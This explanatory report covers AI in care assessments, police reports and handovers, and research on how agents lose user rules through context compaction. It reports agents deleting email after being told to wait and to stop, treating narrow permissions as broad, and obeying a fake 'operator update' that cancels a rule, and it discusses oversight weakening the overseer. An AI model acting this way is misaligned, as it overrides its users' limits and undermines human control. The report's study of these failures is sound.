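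The study used Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and two models from 2019 as benchmarks. It produced 29,616 pairs of summaries, 48 for each person. Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers* reports that Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often in descriptions of men. The model was also more likely to leave out women's needs or describe them in milder terms. In one example from Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*, a summary said an 84-year-old man had a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility", while the summary of the same notes about a woman suggested that she was "independent" despite her limitations.

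Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* reports that, among the newer models, Gemma showed larger gender differences than the 2019 models did, but Llama 3 showed none. The result therefore concerns one model, which was already old by 2026. Google responded that Gemma had reached its third generation. Calderdale's tool uses an OpenAI model, which the study did not test. Rickman also did not follow any summary to a decision about care, so the study cannot show that women received less help as a result.

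The method is more useful to a council than the result. A social worker who reads "independent" in Mrs Ellis's form never sees what the model would have written about a Mr Ellis, and may find the word acceptable. A council could run the swapped-gender test on a few hundred old case notes before it buys a tool and again whenever the supplier replaces the model. The test would detect differences that the model adds, but not those already in the notes.

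### What carers expect from the check

Public support for these tools seems to depend on the human check, even though what that check involves is so unsettled. Meers and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England. Each carer read one of three randomly assigned versions of a care needs assessment. In one, a social worker took notes by hand. In another, an AI tool wrote a summary and a social worker checked it. The third also used the tool but did not mention a check.

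Jed Meers told the CELCIS webinar that ratings fell sharply on almost every measure when the scenario mentioned no check. With a check, the carers rated the AI version higher than handwritten notes for transparency and for gathering enough information for a fair decision, but lower for privacy and for treating the applicant as a person. The participants judged a written story, so the experiment measures what people regard as fair, not whether checking catches errors. They also were not told whether the check took two minutes or an hour. A council that promises a human check may therefore win people's trust without providing the check they have in mind.

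### Police reports and their first drafts

In a joint procedure, the police and the Crown Prosecution Service in England and Wales stress the importance of keeping the original audio when AI transcribes material for criminal cases, according to Lefley. In the United States, there has been a similar argument about the first drafts of police reports written by AI. Axon, which makes police body cameras, sells a product called Draft One that transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a report. The officer fills in marked gaps, edits the text and takes responsibility for it.

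The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found in *Axon's Draft One Is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025) that Draft One did not save the first draft. Once an officer had transferred the text to the police records system, nobody could tell which sentences the AI had written. If the report contradicted the video, the officer could blame the software, and a defence lawyer could not test that claim.

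Axon replied that police had always kept the approved report but not the earlier edits, and that an officer had to review every report. The comparison with ordinary drafts is not very convincing, because an officer writes both the draft and the final version of an ordinary report, while an AI draft is closer to a statement prepared by someone else. An Axon product manager had also said that the company deliberately did not save drafts, to spare police and prosecutors disclosure problems, which is similar to the Post Office's reason for avoiding a review of Horizon.

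California took the opposite approach in SB 524, a law that came into force in January 2026. A report written wholly or partly by AI must say so prominently and name the program, and the officer must sign it to confirm that they have reviewed it and that the facts are correct. The police force must keep the first draft and an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on. Under the law, a draft does not count as the officer's statement, so the officer is not bound by the AI's mistakes in a saved draft.

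With these records, a defence lawyer could compare the footage, the draft and the final report to find which step introduced a false sentence, but only while the police still have the footage. The law doesn't require anyone to make this comparison.

### Keeping the audio, the draft or neither

A first draft would be much less useful in the Ellis case. It would show that the model wrote "independent with washing and dressing" and that the social worker corrected only a street name. Without the audio, nobody could tell from the draft that the model's sentence was wrong, and the draft would mainly make it easier to blame the social worker.

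| What the council keeps | What a reviewer could check nine months later | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Final form only | Whether it fits with other documents | Lowest, though an error about the person may be impossible to disprove |
| First draft and edits | Who or what introduced a sentence | Modest, but false statements survive in a second document |
| Short clips linked to key sentences | Whether those sentences match what the person said | Moderate, because the clips contain voices and sensitive facts |
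| Full transcript | Most of the wording, apart from transcription errors | High, because staff can easily search and copy everything people said |
| Full audio | Words and tone, including anything the form left out | Highest, because it also captures relatives, children and irrelevant remarks |

Clips would have worked for Mrs Ellis because the entry on washing came from the sentence about her daughter. They would not help someone whose main problem was left off the form, because there would be no entry to link a clip to. Only the full audio or an accurate transcript can reveal such an omission.

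JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, regulators and people with experience of care proceedings to decide together how long audio should be kept, taking account of data protection and storage capacity. It does not recommend a fixed period itself. Privacy is probably a harder problem than storage. At 64 kilobits per second, which is ample for speech, an hour of audio takes up about 29 megabytes. An ordinary portable drive could therefore hold recordings of 10,000 one-hour visits, but a single breach could expose them all.

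A council could reduce its need for old recordings by sending people the completed form while the audio still exists. If Mrs Ellis had received hers on 5 February, she would have had four weeks to point out the mistake before the tool deleted the recording, and the social worker could have settled the matter by listening to one sentence. But some people would need help to read the form or remember what they had said, and the helper might be a relative they had discussed in confidence.

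## Experiments on instructions lost when an AI shortens its history

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, described how OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI assistant, had begun deleting her email against her instructions. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue explains that she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The same request had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting messages in bulk. From her phone she asked what it was doing, then told it three times in three minutes to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to her computer.

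According to Yue, the large inbox triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. This does not explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop, because those messages were new. The software may have held them back until the agent finished its current commands, or the agent may have received them and continued anyway.

### How a summary takes the place of the conversation

A language model keeps no record of the earlier steps of a job, so at every step the surrounding software sends it the working history, which contains the user's instructions, the model's earlier replies and the results of any tools it has used. Each email the agent opens makes this history longer. When the history nears the limit of the context window, the software has a model, often the same one, summarise it. The software then discards the history and sends the summary instead.

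In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) shortened histories of about 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) by an average factor of 182, to roughly a page of text.

Suppose the manager in the Ellis case had given the agent all of March's refusals and told it to "notify the clients and close what is open, but ask me before you change a waiting list". After 200 letters, the summary might read "Task: notify refused clients and close open entries. 200 of 340 done." The summary is accurate, but the agent could not tell from it that a condition is missing.

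### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation in a simulated mailbox of 460 emails, most of them from a public archive of messages from the energy company Enron. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download from OpenAI. Its instructions were to go through the whole inbox, suggest what to delete, and not act until the user told it to. Whenever the agent paused, a scripted user replied with a phrase such as "keep going" but never approved a deletion. The delete tool did not require approval, so the emails were safe only if the model followed the instruction to wait.

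The software compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted at least one email in 30 of 100 continuations. In 28 of those 30, the rule was missing from the summary. When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100.

Wang and colleagues ran the agent up to compaction 20 times, saved each checkpoint with its summary, and continued from each one five times with different wordings of "keep going". The 100 continuations are not independent trials, because a bad summary affected all five that started from it. The 30 failures could in principle come from only six summaries, so the true failure rate is much less certain than it would be with 100 independent trials. The finding of no deletions before compaction rests on 20 runs. The drop from 30 to 13 is better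 evidence, because both conditions used the same summaries and the same mailbox.

Losing the rule made a deletion more likely but not certain. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 continuations where the rule was missing (37 per cent), compared with two of the 25 where it survived (8 per cent).

### What summaries keep and drop

To measure how often summaries lose such rules, Wang and colleagues built a test suite called ConPact. They wrote 15 rules, such as "Don't open or read any file in the confidential folder", and inserted each into 150 long histories: 50 ordinary chats, 50 jobs involving tools, and 50 long research tasks. After compaction, a judge model checked whether the summary still contained the rule. In a separate check of 50 summaries, the judge agreed with a human annotator every time. The researchers also tested whether a model working from the summary would follow the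 rule.

On average, the summaries kept only 17 per cent of the rules. In the paper's full results, GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model, kept about half on average, while the other methods, which used open models or simpler ways of cutting text, kept about 6 per cent. Even with the same summarising prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 per cent of the rules in research tasks but less than 7 per cent in chats.

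The chats were unusually hard because the researchers had joined more than a hundred separate conversations to make each chat long enough. They therefore added 126 rules that people had written in real requests to fix software. No method they tried kept more than 29 per cent of these rules.

Users can make a rule a little more likely to survive summarisation. With one summariser, introducing a rule as an important constraint raised its survival rate in tool-based jobs from 24 to 38 per cent. Repeating a rule also helped, but in the chats the benefit levelled off only after about 30 repetitions, more than most people would tolerate.

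A separate extractor worked much better. This small model reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting rule to a list, which the software attaches to the summary. The list kept between 90 and 95 per cent of the rules in all three kinds of history. In the chats it kept 90 per cent, while a summariser told to preserve every lasting rule kept 38 per cent at best. A likely reason is that the extractor never has to find one sentence among 100,000 tokens. The extractor did worst on rules about actions, such as waiting for approval, and lost nearly one in eight of them.

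*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested more directly whether models break a rule because it is missing. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later asked for something the rule prohibited. With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30 per cent of cases. Chen then edited the summaries given to one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when the summary omitted the rule, and never when Chen restored it.

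The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 per cent of cases when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53 per cent when it worked from summaries written by DeepSeek's model. An organisation that tests only the acting model could therefore miss the problem. Violations also rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78 per cent after four rounds.

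Chen's rates are probably higher than those in ordinary use, because the summaries had a tight length limit and every test ended with a request for something the rule forbade. The difference between types of rule is more informative. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for an organisation's own rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, which models tend to follow even without a reminder. A council's rule about waiting lists is one of the organisation's own rules, which no model would know from training.

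### Evidence from real coding sessions

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions between users and a coding agent. A model extracted 269 rules that users had given before a compaction, and a judge model checked whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries kept 81 per cent of the rules, or closer to 75 per cent with a stricter judge model.

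| Type of rule | Share the summary dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6% |
| How to work, such as pausing for review | 36% |
| What to leave alone | 37% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a summariser keeps what it needs to continue the task and can drop a rule about conduct, which is needed only to continue the task correctly. An agent can also reread its files to find out what it is building, but a rule the user mentioned once in conversation may not be recorded anywhere else. Salle and colleagues therefore call current benchmarks compaction-friendly. In the ones they ran, the goal is fixed and the work stays on disk, so an agent can score well after losing its rules.

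Salle and colleagues then checked whether agents broke the dropped rules more often than the kept ones. Among rules that became relevant again after compaction, agents broke 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29 per cent) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19 per cent). If dropping a rule had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a quarter of the time. They do not claim that the loss caused the violations.

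The controlled runs gave a similar result. Agents had to rebuild existing programs under three anti-cheating rules, including a ban on internet access. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. Agents broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 0.6 per cent of cases and a kept rule in 0.3 per cent, a difference that could again be due to chance. With Claude Opus 4.6, 12 runs broke a rule, 10 of them before any compaction, so compaction can't explain those 10.

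### Why the two papers differ

The papers differ on how often a rule disappears and how much its loss matters. The first difference is smaller for similar rules. More than a third of the rules in the coding sessions described what to build, and summaries rarely dropped these. They dropped more than a third of the rules about conduct. Wang and colleagues found much higher losses, but most of the ConPact summaries came from open models, whereas the coding sessions came from Anthropic's Claude Code. The model also made a large difference in the controlled runs. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.7 of the three anti-cheating rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5.

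The effect of losing a rule probably depends on what the rest of the task leads the agent to do. In the inbox experiment, the task was about deleting emails, so an agent could easily read a summary without "don't act until I tell you to" as an order to delete them. Half of the rules dropped in the coding sessions never became relevant again. Agents also broke almost a fifth of the rules that their summaries had kept, which makes any additional effect of losing a rule harder to detect.

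Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment in which they take real sessions, write two versions of each summary that are identical except for one rule, assign the versions at random, and let the agent work until the rule applies. Chen did this on a small scale by editing summaries, with one model and invented tasks. By a standard calculation, detecting a gap as large as 29 against 19 per cent would require about 270 relevant cases in each group, far more than the 24 dropped rules that Salle and colleagues could judge.

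### Notes that outlast the session

Compaction happens within one job, but some agents also write notes for later sessions, and a permission recorded in those notes can become broader than the person intended. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with a phrase such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then wrote a note for its future sessions.

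In a new session, the researchers gave the agent that note and a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as a large payment to an unverified account. Without a note, the two main models skipped the necessary check in less than 1 per cent of cases. With a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66 to 81 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 per cent, depending on the type of task. Raters scored 599 notes from five models and found that 93 per cent gave a broader permission than the user had, which helps to explain the result.

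Giving the agent the original transcript instead of its note usually reduced the problem, but the same two models still acted unsafely in 10 to 60 per cent of cases, even though the transcript showed that the permission concerned a minor chore. Reading the notes would not be a sufficient safeguard, because a note's apparent breadth did not reliably predict the agent's behaviour. Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures and mostly tested models from one developer, so these figures do not show how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

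In the council's case, a manager might tell the agent in February not to ask about duplicate entries and find in March that it no longer asks about anything. A person could then lose control both because compaction drops an instruction to wait and because the agent applies permission to proceed more broadly than intended.

Few tests check whether an agent still obeys a restriction months after receiving it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) notes that most memory benchmarks measure an agent at a single moment, and that none of the benchmarks it compares replace the model or move its stored memory partway through. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) introduces a longer test of 500 sessions, in which agents need procedures and facts about users from earlier sessions. An agent could recall such facts well and still ignore a prohibition from the first session. *The safety failures we are not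 instrumenting* (2026) warns that stored memories can become "silently authoritative", but says the evidence does not show how common this is in deployed systems.

### Keeping limits outside the conversation

The 13 failures after Wang and colleagues restated the rule matter most for design, because the instruction was in the user's latest message when the agent resumed. A better summary would not have prevented one case in which the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. Nor would it have helped in another, where the agent asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool and eventually deleted eight emails.

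Chen tried a stronger form of reminder, called pinning, in which the software keeps a rule's exact wording separate from the text being summarised and reinserts it after every compaction. This added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main tests. But when a later message was disguised as an operator update cancelling the rule, violations rose to 17 per cent. Labelling the rule as impossible to override from within the conversation reduced this only to 10 per cent. Chen concludes that the authority to change a rule has to come through a separate channel that text in the conversation cannot imitate.

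| Where the rule is | Effect of compaction | What can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| In a user's message | The summary may drop it | The agent may ignore it even while it is visible |
| On a list attached to the summary | The list survives | The extractor may miss the rule, or the agent may ignore it |
| Pinned word for word | None | A false update may override it |
| In the permissions of the email or case system | None | Someone may set the permissions too broadly |

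A limit that must hold therefore belongs in the last row. If Yue's agent had been able to read her inbox but not change it, it could still have suggested what to delete. If the email service had offered a switch to cut off the agent's access, she could also have used it from her phone, whether or not the agent read her messages. If the council had given its agent a credential that let it send letters and close finance requests but not edit waiting lists, Mrs Ellis would have kept her place whatever the agent's summary contained.

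Permissions suit rules about distinct acts, such as deleting, paying or publishing. They cannot express an instruction like "ask me if a case looks unusual", because the software would first have to recognise an unusual case. Requiring approval for every step would not solve this, since people soon approve such requests without reading them. An attached list or pinned text is still useful for these rules, though neither guarantees that the AI will follow them.

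The full history is also worth keeping. Salle and colleagues tested a version of compaction that first saves a complete copy to a file, and found that it did not improve the agents' scores. But an appeals officer would need that file to check what the manager had told the agent. If she had only the agent's summary, she might find no waiting-list rule in it and conclude that the manager had never given one.

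## Experiments on handovers and human review

Even with the agent's full history, the appeals officer would have to understand the case well enough to judge it. Hospital doctors face a shorter version of this task when they come on shift and take over someone else's patients. Researchers have tested ways to improve these handovers and measured whether the changes reduce harm to patients.

### The I-PASS programme

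*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested a handover method called I-PASS with trainee doctors in nine children's units in the United States and Canada. The name stands for the method's five parts. The last column of this table applies them to an imaginary conversation between Mrs Ellis's social worker and the chair of the panel.

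| Part | Content | In the Ellis case |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How serious the situation is | She copes only on good days |
| Patient summary | What has happened and what the plan is | Her daughter puts everything out before she washes and dresses |
| Action list | What someone still has to do | The occupational therapist has yet to visit |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What could change, and what to do then | If her daughter goes away, she will need help every morning |
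| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver repeats the main points back | The chair says Mrs Ellis is independent, and the social worker corrects her |

The doctors learned an acronym, attended a two-hour workshop and spent an hour practising handovers through role play. Senior doctors learned to observe handovers and give feedback, and each hospital ran a campaign to keep the method in use.

Starmer and colleagues measured errors at each hospital for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and then measured again for six months at the same time of year as before. Research nurses searched records and staff reports for possible errors five days a week. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

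| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent. The changes in unpreventable harm and medication errors were small enough to be due to chance. Spoken handovers took barely longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4 before.

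The study had no control group of hospitals, so something else that changed during those months could explain part of the fall. The steady rate of unpreventable harm counts against a general change in the patients or in how staff recorded incidents. But the nurses who looked for errors knew whether the programme had started, and the two doctors agreed on only about 70 per cent of classifications. The hospitals introduced all the parts together, so the results don't show whether repeating the main points back helped more than the workshop or the posters.

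One hospital also had an unusually large drop in errors, from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions. Across the other eight, errors fell by 17 per cent, from 21.4 to 17.8 per 100 admissions. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant drop, although their written and spoken handovers had improved.

Better handovers may therefore be necessary but not enough. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handovers and found that eight of nine elements were still better after 18 months. Readmissions and the other clinical outcomes they compared did not change significantly. Evidence for other formats is weaker. *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* describes the evidence for SBAR, a widely used four-part format, as low-certainty.

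I-PASS also depends on a sender who is still there to answer questions, and the appeals officer doesn't have one. The council could have used the full method in March, when the panel could phone the social worker, but only the written parts by December.

### Handover notes written by AI

Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, trained a model on the records of emergency patients at a New York hospital. Three emergency physicians compared its notes for 50 patients with doctors' notes. They scored the AI notes 4.06 out of 5 for safety and the doctors' notes 4.50. They found no life-threatening risk in either set, but 7.3 per cent of their overall safety ratings for the AI notes indicated a risk one step short of life-threatening, compared with 0.7 per cent for the doctors' notes.

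Invented facts caused little of this risk. The physicians worried more about missing information and faulty logic, such as wrong conclusions drawn from correct facts. The AI notes scored higher than the doctors' notes on automatic measures, which compared each note's wording with a reference text and the source records. A hospital relying on these scores would have chosen the notes its own physicians considered less safe.

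These results come from Llama 2, a 2023 model. The researchers' affiliations included a company, Abstractive Health. The three physicians had also helped prepare the training data, so they were not independent judges.

In another study, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025), emergency staff rated GPT-4 summaries during their shifts. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) checked summaries of 100 emergency visits in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. TechTarget, a technology news outlet, reports that physicians used AI-written discharge summaries in 57 per cent of cases.

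| Source | Notes rated | Main errors | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartman and colleagues | 50 | Incorrect content in 9.6%, against 2.0% for doctors | 4.06 out of 5, against 4.50 |
| *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* | 50 | Six reports of omissions, eight of disputed descriptions | Concerns in 6% |
| Williams and colleagues | 100 | Omissions in 47%, invented content in 42%, inaccuracies in 10% | Low average potential for harm |
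| TechTarget | 100 | Omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20%, invented content in 2% | No potential for harm in 88% |

The share of notes with invented content ranges from 2 to 42 per cent, probably as much because raters defined an invention differently as because the models differed. Omissions are common throughout. The raters could find them because they had treated the patient or could read the full record. A doctor on the receiving ward has neither advantage and may see only a note that looks complete.

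A person's summary might omit as much as an AI's. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated general practice records, reports that AI summaries were less likely than clinicians' summaries to leave out important information, although the AI summaries scored slightly lower overall (7.00 out of 10, against 7.39). The clinicians needed a median of just over seven minutes to read a record, which is most of a standard ten-minute UK appointment, so a reviewer with less time has to rely on a summary.

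Three Taiwanese hospitals gave nurses handover drafts from Google's Gemini, which each nurse had to verify. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (2026) reports that the average time per patient, across hospitals and shifts, fell from between 3.5 and 4.3 minutes in the month before the change to between 1.2 and 2.5 minutes in the three months after it. These times run from opening a patient's handover to confirming the text, so they include the check. The nurses may have saved time by no longer collecting test results from separate systems or by reading less carefully, and the times alone do not show which.

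The hospitals also changed what the nurse contributes. The old form had a blank field for recommendations, which the model now fills in. Recommending what the next nurse should watch for takes judgement, unlike copying a blood test from another system. A nurse who confirms the model's recommendation is in much the same position as the Ming emperors Niu describes, who approved drafts that others had written.

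An alternative is to keep the worker's own account and have software compare it with the system's logs. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 half-finished tasks in a controlled environment. The software turned both sources into lists of facts, matched them, marked conflicts, and recorded where each fact came from. A language model then wrote the report. The combined report preserved more useful information than either source alone, and contained much less misinformation than a report from a language model that simply summarised the same two sources.

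The workers' accounts included advice on strategy that was not in any log, which is a good reason to keep asking people for such accounts. Bishop and colleagues estimated how much searching each report would save, but they did not have anyone take over a task, so they cannot say whether a successor would have done better.

### Four ways a review can fail

Even a good handover note needs a reader who will disagree with it when it is wrong, and **automation bias** makes that less likely. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from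 82 to about 46 per cent.

These radiologists had the image in front of them and still followed wrong advice more often than not. The more experienced ones did so considerably less often, but even they were sometimes misled.

**Anchoring** is the pull of a number or opinion that someone meets before forming their own. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack demonstrated it in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006) by asking German lawyers to sentence a fictional shoplifter after rolling dice loaded to total three or nine. The average sentence was 5.3 months after a three and 7.8 months after a nine, although the dice obviously had nothing to do with the case. A care form that says "independent" at the top is much more relevant than a dice roll, so a panel has more reason to let it influence them.

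People can also lose **situation awareness**, which is perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, and then made the system fail. People who had let the system decide took longer to decide on their own than people who had worked without it. They had seen the relevant information but understood less of what it meant. Similarly, someone who has watched an agent send 200 letters may know that it sent them but be unable to say which cases it treated differently.

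**Approval fatigue** sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues showed people permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones over three weeks. Participants heeded fewer of the warnings over time. The decline was much slower in a group whose warnings kept changing appearance, which suggests that repetition was part of the cause.

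Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) measured a related effect in the records of 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder the software displayed during a patient's visit, clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder. The study was observational, and visits with more reminders may differ in other ways. The clinicians dismissed reminders, whereas users of agents tend to approve requests, but both responses are the quickest way to clear the message.

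An overseer's own preferences can also affect oversight. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. The system was either discriminatory or designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow both, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their decisions were less biased by gender with the fair system, though their own biases still had an effect. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

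This kind of bias is hard to spot in any single case, as with the care summaries in Rickman's study. Replacing the discriminatory system helped more than asking a person to oversee it.

### Reviewing the work of an agent

The trace an agent gives its reviewer, a step-by-step account of its reasoning and actions, can run to thousands of words. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft report three studies of people who reviewed such traces. Participants found ordinary traces cumbersome. With a new display the researchers designed, they found errors faster and felt more confident in their verdicts, but the verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate.

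Reviewers could use the time saved to look at more cases. But the extra confidence is a risk, because people who feel sure are less likely to ask a colleague or open the source. If an organisation tested the new display by asking its staff whether they liked it, it would conclude that oversight had improved.

People had difficulty partly because they brought their own assumptions about what counted as a correct answer and changed their criteria along the way. A clearer trace does not help with this. The appeals officer could follow every step the agent took to close Mrs Ellis's entries and still have to decide whether "anything still open" should have included a waiting list.

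Reviewing a plan before the agent starts is quicker. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, with varying user involvement at each stage. This worked well when the plan was good and the user took part where necessary, but people also trusted plans that were plausible but wrong.

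*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar habit among experienced software developers, who assume that an agent's plan accurately describes what it will do. A plan for the council's agent might have read "notify refused clients, then close open entries", and most managers would have approved it.

Time pressure makes thorough review even harder. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some did better by working out where the system was likely to be weak and checking there. The workshops were small and did not measure accuracy, so they are better evidence of how people approach such a task than of what works.

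### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems get worse with practice. An agent produces more material than its user can examine, so the user approves requests without much thought. Because the agent also does the underlying work, the user has fewer chances to use the knowledge that a good review requires. They summarise the result as "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which pointed out that operators of an automated plant lose the skills they will need if the automation fails.

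They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it in training. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make the next round of review even weaker. An agent might also learn which failures its users tend to miss.

The strongest evidence for the first part of this argument comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations performed without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 per cent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards.

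The comparison was not randomised, and the patients whom doctors examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. If the effect is real, it appeared within months among experienced specialists. But the comparison is only indirect evidence about people whose job is to supervise AI, because these doctors used it in their own work.

Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite has the same gap. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This may reflect less effort on the essay, and it does not show that the writers became worse at judging essays. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper with no new data, and they call the feedback loop "potential". Each link in the loop is plausible, and some, such as people's preference for agreeable systems, have experimental support. But the cited studies do not establish that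 approvals by tired reviewers have made any particular agent harder to oversee.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine gives the user results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This shows that the new task is harder, but people do learn hard tasks, so only longer studies could settle the question. The mammography experiment also supports their concern, because experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as novices. An organisation that lets its staff's expertise decline therefore loses one of its better protections against wrong advice.

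A council might notice this only after several years, because today's social workers have written assessments without AI and know what a tool is likely to leave out. A recruit who has only corrected AI drafts may never learn to ask how someone described as "independent" manages on a bad day.

### What the evidence supports among the remedies

To counter these effects, Mitchell and colleagues propose *friction*, meaning steps that slow the reviewer down. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several kinds of friction with 199 people, such as having them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. With friction, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when the system only explained itself, but they still followed some. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. Friction mainly helped people who enjoy demanding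 mental work, and they may need it least.

Writing down one's own view before seeing the AI's can also make people too sceptical of the AI. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to interpret X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They seem to have anchored on their own answers instead of the AI's. The extra step did not slow them down.

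The method would not have helped the council's panel, which had only the form. Friction helps a reviewer use evidence, but cannot supply it.

Planting errors for reviewers to find has some experimental support. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people search for objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Serious errors in AI notes may be similarly rare, and adding a few deliberate ones would make reviewers expect to find something. It would also let an organisation measure how many errors its reviewers catch. The council would have to make sure nobody acted on a false entry, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could turn to other uses.

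*Breaks and rotation* address a well-established decline in attention. Norman Mackworth showed in the 1940s that people watching for rare signals missed more of them after the first half hour. But every change of reviewer creates another handover. When American hospitals shortened trainee doctors' hours, the number of handovers increased, which was one reason for developing I-PASS. Rotation probably suits reviewers of short, separate cases better than someone who follows one agent through a long job, unless the organisation also puts effort into the handover.

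Regular *practice without AI* should help to preserve skills, though some may need it more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the moving map. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation was flying did better at these tasks. By analogy, social workers would gain more from occasionally writing a whole assessment from a conversation than from typing practice. The study compared pilots at one point in time, so it cannot show how much practice would be enough.

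### From minutes of testing to months of process

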